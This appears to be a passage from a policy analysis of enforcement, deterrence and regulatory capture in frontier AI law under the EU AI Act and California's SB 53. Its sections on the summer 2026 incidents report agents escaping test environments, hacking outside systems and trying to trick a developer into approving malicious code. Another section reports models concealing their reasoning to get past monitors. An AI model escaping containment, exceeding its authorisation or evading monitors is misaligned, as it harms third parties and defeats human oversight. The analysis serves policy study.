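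Becker pointed out that very severe punishments can also become less likely, with p falling as L rises, because judges or juries may be unwilling to convict. If developers put the chance of the six-month withdrawal at only 5%, its expected cost is $19 million. A 30% chance of the $138 million fine has an expected cost of $41 million, so the smaller sanction deters more.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way round this problem in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base, where most cases end. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. Intermediate steps let the regulator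 respond to small breaches in proportion, and each harsher step is easier to justify when a company keeps resisting. Even if the regulator never suspends or revokes a licence, the possibility gives companies a reason to settle earlier.

The AI Act has most of these steps. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the danger. The Commission can make those commitments binding. It can also request specific safety measures, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn. SB 53's penalty clause sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and includes no power to suspend a model, so a developer willing to pay has little more to fear under that clause. The European steps' deterrent effect depends on whether developers expect the Commission to use them, and its powers are still new. The United States did force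 Anthropic to withdraw models in June 2026, but it used national-security powers to do so.

### Liability, investors and reputation

Courts can impose losses far larger than any regulatory fine if a model causes serious harm. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If releasing a month early added even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion judgment, the expected cost would be $100 million, more than the $85 million gain. However, an injured person would have to show that the developer was legally responsible. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount add nothing to deterrence, although they may matter most to the public.

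SB 53 adds little civil liability. It gives private individuals no right to sue a developer for breaking its rules, as The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation, and can ask a court for an injunction. This protection affects p more than L, since a developer that breaks its own safety framework has to worry that staff who know will report it.

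The penalties in Article 101 and SB 53 fall on the developer, but its executives decide whether to release a model, and they may own a great deal of the company's stock. An executive who gains personally from a launch may accept a fine that the shareholders will pay. Personal liability would change that calculation, especially if it included prison. Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence by the earnings and freedom the offender loses, so it is generally higher for people who could earn more outside. A short sentence for a frontier developer's chief executive could therefore deter more than a fine that is trivial for the company, though prosecutors would have to prove the executive's own responsibility.

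A developer that sells shares to the public can also face lawsuits from investors and action by the securities regulator if it misleads investors. Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 pages to risks, including models that behave in self-preserving ways and capabilities that advance faster than the company's safety measures. These warnings inform investors, but they also protect the company, since investors can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed in advance.

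Investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in the autumn of 2026. A loss of confidence that took 1% off that value would cost the company's owners $15 billion, over 100 times the EU fine based on 2025 turnover. The valuation had been roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, before the company disclosed some financial details, so it can move by much more than 1%. But investors respond to expected profits, and might welcome an early release unless they thought the breach would lead to lost customers, lawsuits or a ban.

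The risk of losing customers can also deter a developer. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. If 25 of them left over a safety breach, the company would lose at least $250 million in annual sales. But they would leave only if they learned of the breach, cared about it and had a good alternative.

OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the autumn of 2026 after deciding that the model fell short of its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The decision followed several incidents in which OpenAI's models had behaved in unintended ways. OpenAI cancelled the launch without being fined, which is evidence that a frontier developer may wait even with a lot of money at stake. It is evidence of regulatory leverage only if the prospect of official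 action influenced the decision, and OpenAI could have had commercial or ethical reasons of its own.

The third premise therefore holds for SB 53's fines and sometimes for the AI Act's. It is much less convincing when L includes withdrawal and liability, if developers think these are likely enough to plan for.

### How a low safety standard can backfire

A rule that every company obeys can still fail if it sets too low a standard for the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a mathematical model, where "weak" regulation means a low standard rather than a small or unlikely penalty.

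The model has a developer, which creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. They act in the following order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer will receive a share δ and the specialist the rest.
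3. The developer builds the system and brings its safety to a level β₀.
4. The specialist adapts the system and brings its safety to a final level β₁, which can't be lower than β₀.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either company has refused to take part, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version customers pay only for safety, so revenue is r × β₁. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

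Developer's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each company adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies were already achieving. The developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then pays for all 0.49 units and earns only about 0.005, but this is better than the zero it would get by refusing. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. Final safety falls to 0.49, even though nobody has broken the rule.

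The drop is small in this example, but a lower minimum can make it larger. If the split stays equal, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. At 0.5 or above, final safety can't fall below its unregulated level, because the law requires at least that much. Laufer and colleagues prove that if the rule applies only to the specialist, some minimum will reduce safety however the two companies share the revenue. In their example, safety also falls to 0.49 when the companies renegotiate the split after hearing the rule.

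Stronger rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the final product to 1. Each company now adds 0.5 units and earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation, while safety doubles. A promise alone could not have achieved this. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by keeping its word, and the developer would end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. The law is a commitment device that lets each company rely on the other's investment. Companies therefore also have a reason to ask for regulation that is unrelated to keeping out competitors.

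Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies gain whenever each company's minimum is slightly above what it would do without regulation and the specialist's minimum rises by twice as much as the developer's. The proof doesn't cover every strong rule. If compliance costs a company more than its share of the revenue, it will refuse to take part and the product will disappear.

These results depend on several simplifications. The model assumes that both companies always obey, which leaves out the problem of deterrence. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and that customers pay more for a safer product. In a second version, customers also pay for performance. Laufer and colleagues calculated almost 50,000 variations of this version and again found both effects. Neither version includes a rival frontier developer, so the developer can't fall behind a rival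 by spending more on safety.

In the model, regulating only the use of AI, the approach Koonin considers feasible, can backfire. The AI Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Regulating the developer alone can raise safety in the model, though not as much as regulating both companies. The backfiring occurs only if a specialist can supply the safety the developer leaves out. A hospital software company can add checks to a medical chatbot, but it can't stop another customer from using the underlying model to plan an attack.

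## What enforcing a frontier AI law requires

The fourth premise is that regulators lack the capacity to enforce their rules against frontier developers. If so, p is small, and even a very large L may not deter a breach.

### Four parts of enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is a regulator's practical ability to detect a breach, prove it and impose a consequence. The regulator needs access to information about what a developer has done, the skill to judge that information, the legal power to act on its judgement, and the willingness to use that power. A failure at any of these points lets the developer escape, so the chance of a sanction is roughly

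p = access × skill × power × willingness

Each term is the chance that a case survives that stage if it has survived the earlier ones. If the chance is 80% at every stage, p is 41%. That is more than the 22% at which a six-month withdrawal from the EU outweighed an early release in the previous section, but less than the 62% needed for the $138 million fine. If willingness fell to 20%, p would drop to 10%. Better engineers who raised skill from 80% to 90% would then lift p only to about 12%.

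UK AISI has the skill and, so far, the access, but no legal power. The EU's AI Office has had strong legal powers since August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has enough skilled people and whether the Commission will use those powers.

### Staff and money

Most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (May 2026), Christoph judged the office significantly underresourced for its mandate. He cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit.

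Developers have far more money than any of these bodies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in CAISI's annual $10 million about every 78 minutes. UK AISI's £66 million is less than 1% of the $10 billion or more that a frontier developer spends each year on research and development. A regulator doesn't need to match these sums, because testing a model costs much less than building one. But regulators and developers hire from the same small group of engineers, and a developer can outbid a regulator for almost any of them.

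CAISI is constrained by more than money. Its staff were reporting to the White House in November, according to AP. If political officials direct the staff, they can also influence which findings lead to action. CAISI would then have a problem with its willingness to act, which a larger budget couldn't solve.

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June to help enforce the AI Act, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to carry out evaluations.

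### From an information request to a fine

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers to offer access to their models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. UK AISI, which has no power to compel developers, had already tested Mythos, so at that point it knew more about the model than the Commission, which is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act.

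The Act now gives the Commission and its AI Office a series of steps:

1. **Request information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluate the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
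3. **Request measures.** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine.** The Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and hears the reply before it decides.

The European Commission can request information, test a model or ask for measures without first opening proceedings. But it can request measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs the skill to carry out a convincing evaluation before it can legally request them.

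The European Commission has unusually strong powers to inspect AI models. Its procedural regulation of July 2026 allows it to ask for a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what testers do, so that the developer can't tell what they are looking for.

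The same regulation prevents a rich company from overwhelming a small office with long arguments. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and its answer can't exceed 50 pages, although it can put supporting evidence in annexes. The developer can still go to court afterwards, where its legal budget will matter more.

The European Commission plans to start with technical dialogues with developers and use its formal powers where dialogue falls short, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers have had to follow the rules since August 2025, so the Commission had a year of these dialogues before it could compel anyone to comply.

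### The testing incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving the models a real internet connection instead of a simulated one, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

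UK AISI had a similar failure in its own tests. Wright (2026) recounts in *AI Round-Up* that between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. A public body that tests frontier models therefore takes on some of the danger itself, and needs secure facilities and staff to monitor them.

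Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). This is encouraging evidence about regulators' access to information, since the developers reported embarrassing failures to a regulator that could not yet fine them. But Hugging Face and the other victims might have exposed the incidents anyway, so a failure that stayed inside a company's network would be a harder test of its candour.

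### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Wright dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is almost certainly wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the Commission's enforcement by Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, on the weekend of the 29th.

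More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 companies were asked about copyright and training data.

The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor use after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. Those companies risk a fine if they ignore a formal request, which they did not risk by declining the informal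 dialogues.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Both had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission at first declined to name any recipients, but the two companies' names were public by 9 October, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

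According to KultureGeek, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. The Commission was still asking for these basic facts months after the developers first briefed it. By late November it had sent each developer two requests, and it received their replies on 24 November.

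In early December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not penalised either company.

### Willingness to act

Four months from the first powers to planned proceedings is fairly quick for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

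The Commission has also fined large American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favour its own services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This is a clear case of a regulator getting a very rich company to change a valuable product. But the case concerned competition law, where the Commission has decades of experience, and a search page is easier to inspect than a frontier model.

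Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could hurt the EU politically, because President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission could instead close the matter by accepting binding commitments, but the success of that approach would depend on what the developers promised. Keeping test systems disconnected from the internet, with outside inspection, would change how the companies work, while a promise to review their procedures might not change anything.

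### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Commission has to show that the Act applied to the summer incidents before it can fine anyone over them. The companies were testing the models internally, and the Act's duties mostly begin when a developer places a model on the EU market.

Two provisions support the view that the AI Act does not cover internal deployment. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out these provisions and the arguments for coverage, and regards the question as open.

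The argument for coverage that Pistillo finds most persuasive is that a developer puts an AI system into service when it lets its own staff use it. Developers rarely give staff a bare model. They connect it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The duties for models would then apply before any customer had seen the product.

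This argument works better for everyday use by staff than for a security test, since the Act explicitly lists testing among the excluded activities. It also relies on a recital, and recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create duties. The OpenAI incident may fall between testing and use. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If OpenAI's staff were also using that model for ordinary work, Pistillo's argument could apply to it. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

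A Commission official has taken a different position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* and expects that such a broad interpretation could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Nobody supplied the escaped models to a customer, so it is hard to see how they reached the market in the ordinary sense.

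Under the official's interpretation, the duties begin only after the precautions have failed. They could still influence developers before then, because a company that faces a fine for any escape has a reason to secure its tests beforehand. But the interpretation does little about a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

The Commission may also argue that the developers failed to assess risks during their internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. That argument wouldn't depend on whether a model escaped, but the Commission would have to overcome the research exemption. The companies may have another defence, because the incidents took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

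If the EU AI Act doesn't cover models that developers use internally, the AI Office will see the most capable models only after their developers have been using them for some time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average. Companies use these internal models to help build the next generation. California's SB 53 is clearer on internal use. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks.

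### Judging models that are hard to monitor

Even with full access, testers may misjudge what they see. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and required great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how far people can still monitor models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

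Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs of deception. But UK AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

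For an outside regulator, this makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety. An evaluator who queries a model over the internet sees its answers and perhaps some of its reasoning, and both now reveal less about the model. The Commission's right to demand weights and inspect a model's internal state while it runs is therefore more valuable. But methods for interpreting internal states are imperfect, and UK AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers have the same difficulty with their own models, so part of the problem is a gap in the science that regulators couldn't close by hiring more staff.

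The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts, according to etailment. It will also need independent evaluators, and its procedural regulation requires it to consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Model-testing companies often work for developers, so this check could exclude some of the most experienced people from an already small pool.

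The AI Office needs little technical skill to prove some breaches, such as a developer's failure to publish a training-data summary or to report a serious incident on time. It can enforce these duties even if nobody fully understands the model. Proving that a developer's safety measures were inadequate will be much harder, because the AI Office must show what the model could do and what a careful developer would have done about it.

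### Whether a small office can be enough

The staff figures look less alarming given how few companies are involved. A data-protection authority may have to watch hundreds of thousands of firms, but the safety requests went to about ten. The AI Office has 40 people in its safety unit, or about four for each company. Its staff can get to know each company's models and employees, remember what it promised last time, and compare its answers with those of its rivals. They don't have to find the developers or work out which ones matter.

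Developers and outside experts also do much of the work, and the office doesn't have to test every model. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and a full evaluation takes five specialists two months. Forty specialists who did nothing else could complete 48 evaluations a year, enough for every model. If an evaluation instead took ten specialists three months, the same forty specialists could complete only 16. But if developers couldn't predict which models the office would choose, they would still face a 40% chance of evaluation for each model.

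These invented figures are generous, because the same people must also read replies, prepare legal cases and respond to incidents. Their workload can grow with the number of models and incidents even if the number of companies stays at ten. The AI Office also enforces the copyright rules, and it oversees AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Four people per company could probably check documents and pursue an obvious breach, but they would struggle to follow daily work inside a developer with thousands of employees. For this reason, some proposals would place supervisors in the companies permanently.

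The reply also assumes that the few companies don't all need attention at once, but several did in the summer of 2026. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the scientific panel about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Developers build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so a new kind of failure is likely to appear at several of them within weeks. An office large enough for only one investigation at a time could fall months behind while developers kept releasing models.

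## Regulatory capture and industry influence on AI laws

Even a skilled and determined regulator can only enforce the rules it has. The fifth premise is that the AI industry gets legislators to drop or weaken costly rules before anyone has to obey them.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad law that politicians wrote without industry influence is therefore not capture.

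Officials have to rely on industry expertise to some extent, because developers know the most about their own models. Lobbying may fail, and when it succeeds, it may be because the company is right. For example, a developer might object that a proposed test takes six months and measures nothing useful. If the regulator confirms this and drops the test, the developer saves a lot of money without any loss to the public.

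Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry meant to cause this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly done so. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that Carpenter also warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't prove capture.

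Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which industry reduces the benefits of a regulation that still helps the public, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation at all. A weakly captured law can still give a regulator some leverage, so evidence of capture alone doesn't show that regulators can't shape frontier AI development.

The first step in proving capture is particularly hard for AI. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. People who disagree about how much innovation should count will also disagree about whether a weakened law is the result of capture.

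### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In Stigler's classic case, established companies use the state's power to keep out new competitors. Later scholars extended the idea to companies that weaken or block rules.

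Companies have an advantage in lobbying because their interests are concentrated. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $500 million and be worth $3 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $900 million, so the rule is worth having. But few people will read a bill for $3, and each person gets the benefit whether or not they help win it. The developer has $500 million at stake and doesn't have to share the savings. If it spends $2 million on lobbying, it profits as long as this lowers the chance of the rule by more than 0.4 percentage points.

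AI companies sometimes face organised opponents as well as the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists other well-organised groups whose income AI may threaten, including universities, health-care providers, lawyers and media companies. It treats their influence as a further reason to distrust a central AI regulator, since they could push the regulator to protect them from AI. AI companies also disagree with one another, and may pay for lobbying on both sides of a bill.

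### How control of information can capture a regulator

A company can also influence regulators by controlling what they know. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in a 1991 paper in which a company's costs are either high or low and the legislature doesn't know which. The legislature has to offer terms a high-cost company could accept, so a low-cost company makes extra profit. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. The company loses the extra profit if the agency reports this, but if the agency keeps quiet, the legislature can't tell whether it is hiding proof or found none.

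The company is therefore willing to give up part of its extra profit to keep the agency quiet. It doesn't have to offer cash, since an official might value the prospect of a well-paid job just as much. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by changing the terms so that the company gains less from its secret. Laffont and Tirole find that an industry has more power when it wants to keep the legislature ignorant than when it wants to inform it.

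A frontier AI developer could tell legislators that a safety test would delay a release by three months when its engineers expect a delay of two weeks. An official who discovers this but hopes to work for the developer one day has a reason not to tell them.

Industry can also capture regulators through the information it gives them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), citing a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, lists two of the subtler routes to capture as regulators' dependence on industry information and the professional networks they share with industry. If a developer runs fifteen tests and shows a regulator only the ten best results, the regulator may honestly reach the conclusion the developer wanted. The European Commission's powers to demand documents and inspect models reduce this danger, but legislators usually have no such powers when drafting a law.

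### What experts, news articles and public comments reveal

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. The experts mentioned these most often:

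| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Choosing which information to release or withhold | 9 |
| Officials' deference to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

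Most of the experts didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but most feared that its influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only four said that donations and gifts were important at the time. Just three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

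These are the opinions of a small group of experts, some of whom the researchers found through personal referrals. The interviews took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about capture of enforcement. The ranking can help show where to look for capture, but it doesn't measure how often companies succeed.

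*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent kinds were attempts to frame public debate, and evasion of the law, which includes both disregarding existing laws and interpreting them contentiously. The articles also contained recurring arguments against rules, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

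The count depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters' coverage of three periods between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because companies do most of it in private, where reporters seldom see it.

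The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences through discussion. The list of mechanisms includes hyping a technology and sponsoring events, which companies can do without changing any law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study therefore counts attempts at influence rather than cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues do not say whether these attempts changed regulation, but they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

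Tran and colleagues studied a more formal channel, the written comments that American agencies often invite from the public before they make a rule. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI consultations by federal agencies and counted the sources that each one cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have cited the most sources.

Businesses cited fewer sources in their public comments than any other type of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

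However, a developer's main advantage is what it knows about its own models, and it often has no published source to cite for that knowledge. A company can also say more in a private meeting than it would in a public comment. Because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule, the researchers couldn't test whether the comments changed anything. Of the earlier studies they review, some found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while an analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

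### What California and New York removed from their bills

The drafting histories of particular laws are better evidence because they show which duties disappeared. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models that included independent audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom argued instead in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their use.

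Both explanations could be true. Companies opposed the bill and got the result they wanted, but people outside the industry could also accept Newsom's argument. A cheap model used in a hospital may well be more dangerous than an expensive one that writes advertisements. But if the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its general capability matters a great deal, and size was a reasonable guide to that. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the veto is good evidence of industry influence but doesn't prove capture.

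Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year after the veto. It left out the audits, and legislators cut its maximum penalty to a tenth of the original figure. Large developers have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to let an outsider check their work or wait for anyone's permission to release a model. OpenAI and other companies raised concerns even about this narrower bill. Wiener took their opposition as a sign that the bill was "actually doing something", and thinks the audits could return under California's next governor.

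New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It required them to publish safety protocols, disclose serious incidents, and ensure that their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in economic losses. The last duty was potentially the most expensive, because a company that couldn't meet it would have had to hold a model back.

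Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They didn't all favour industry, since they also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

In both states, the requirements that survived were mostly ones that placed little burden on frontier developers, as the fifth premise predicts. But both states passed laws over the objections of some of the richest companies in the world, which would be surprising if industry controlled the result. If this was capture at all, the record fits weak capture better than strong capture.

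### Postponement in Europe and repeal in Colorado

A company can also benefit if legislators keep a law but delay it, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies had campaigned to "simplify" the AI Act, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the European Commission accepted their arguments uncritically. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a figure that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

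The Commission also had a public reason for the delay, which was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready. Starting on time would have left many businesses unsure how to comply. This justifies a delay until the standards exist, but not dropping any of the duties.

The EU didn't postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which bind frontier developers, in the same way. Enforcement of those rules began in August 2026. If lobbying explains the delay to the high-risk rules, frontier developers lobbied less successfully than the much larger group of businesses that use AI in recruitment, medicine and other sensitive areas.

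There is more evidence of industry influence on the Code of Practice, which shows developers how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Developers took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues report that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study also described attempts to narrow the Act itself before it passed, by raising the computing-power threshold for the most advanced models. Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

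Colorado's legislators went further than the EU, postponing and then repealing the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. The law mainly covered decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, so its repeal is weak evidence about frontier rules. Voters have since elected one of the law's architects, Manny Rutinel, to Congress.

### The campaign against state laws

A company that dislikes several state laws can try to have the federal government override them all at once, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress twice rejected limits on state AI laws in 2025 because of opposition in both parties, according to the news site NOTUS.

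President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so he directed federal officials to challenge such laws in court and to put financial pressure on the states. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. Wiener said it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same.

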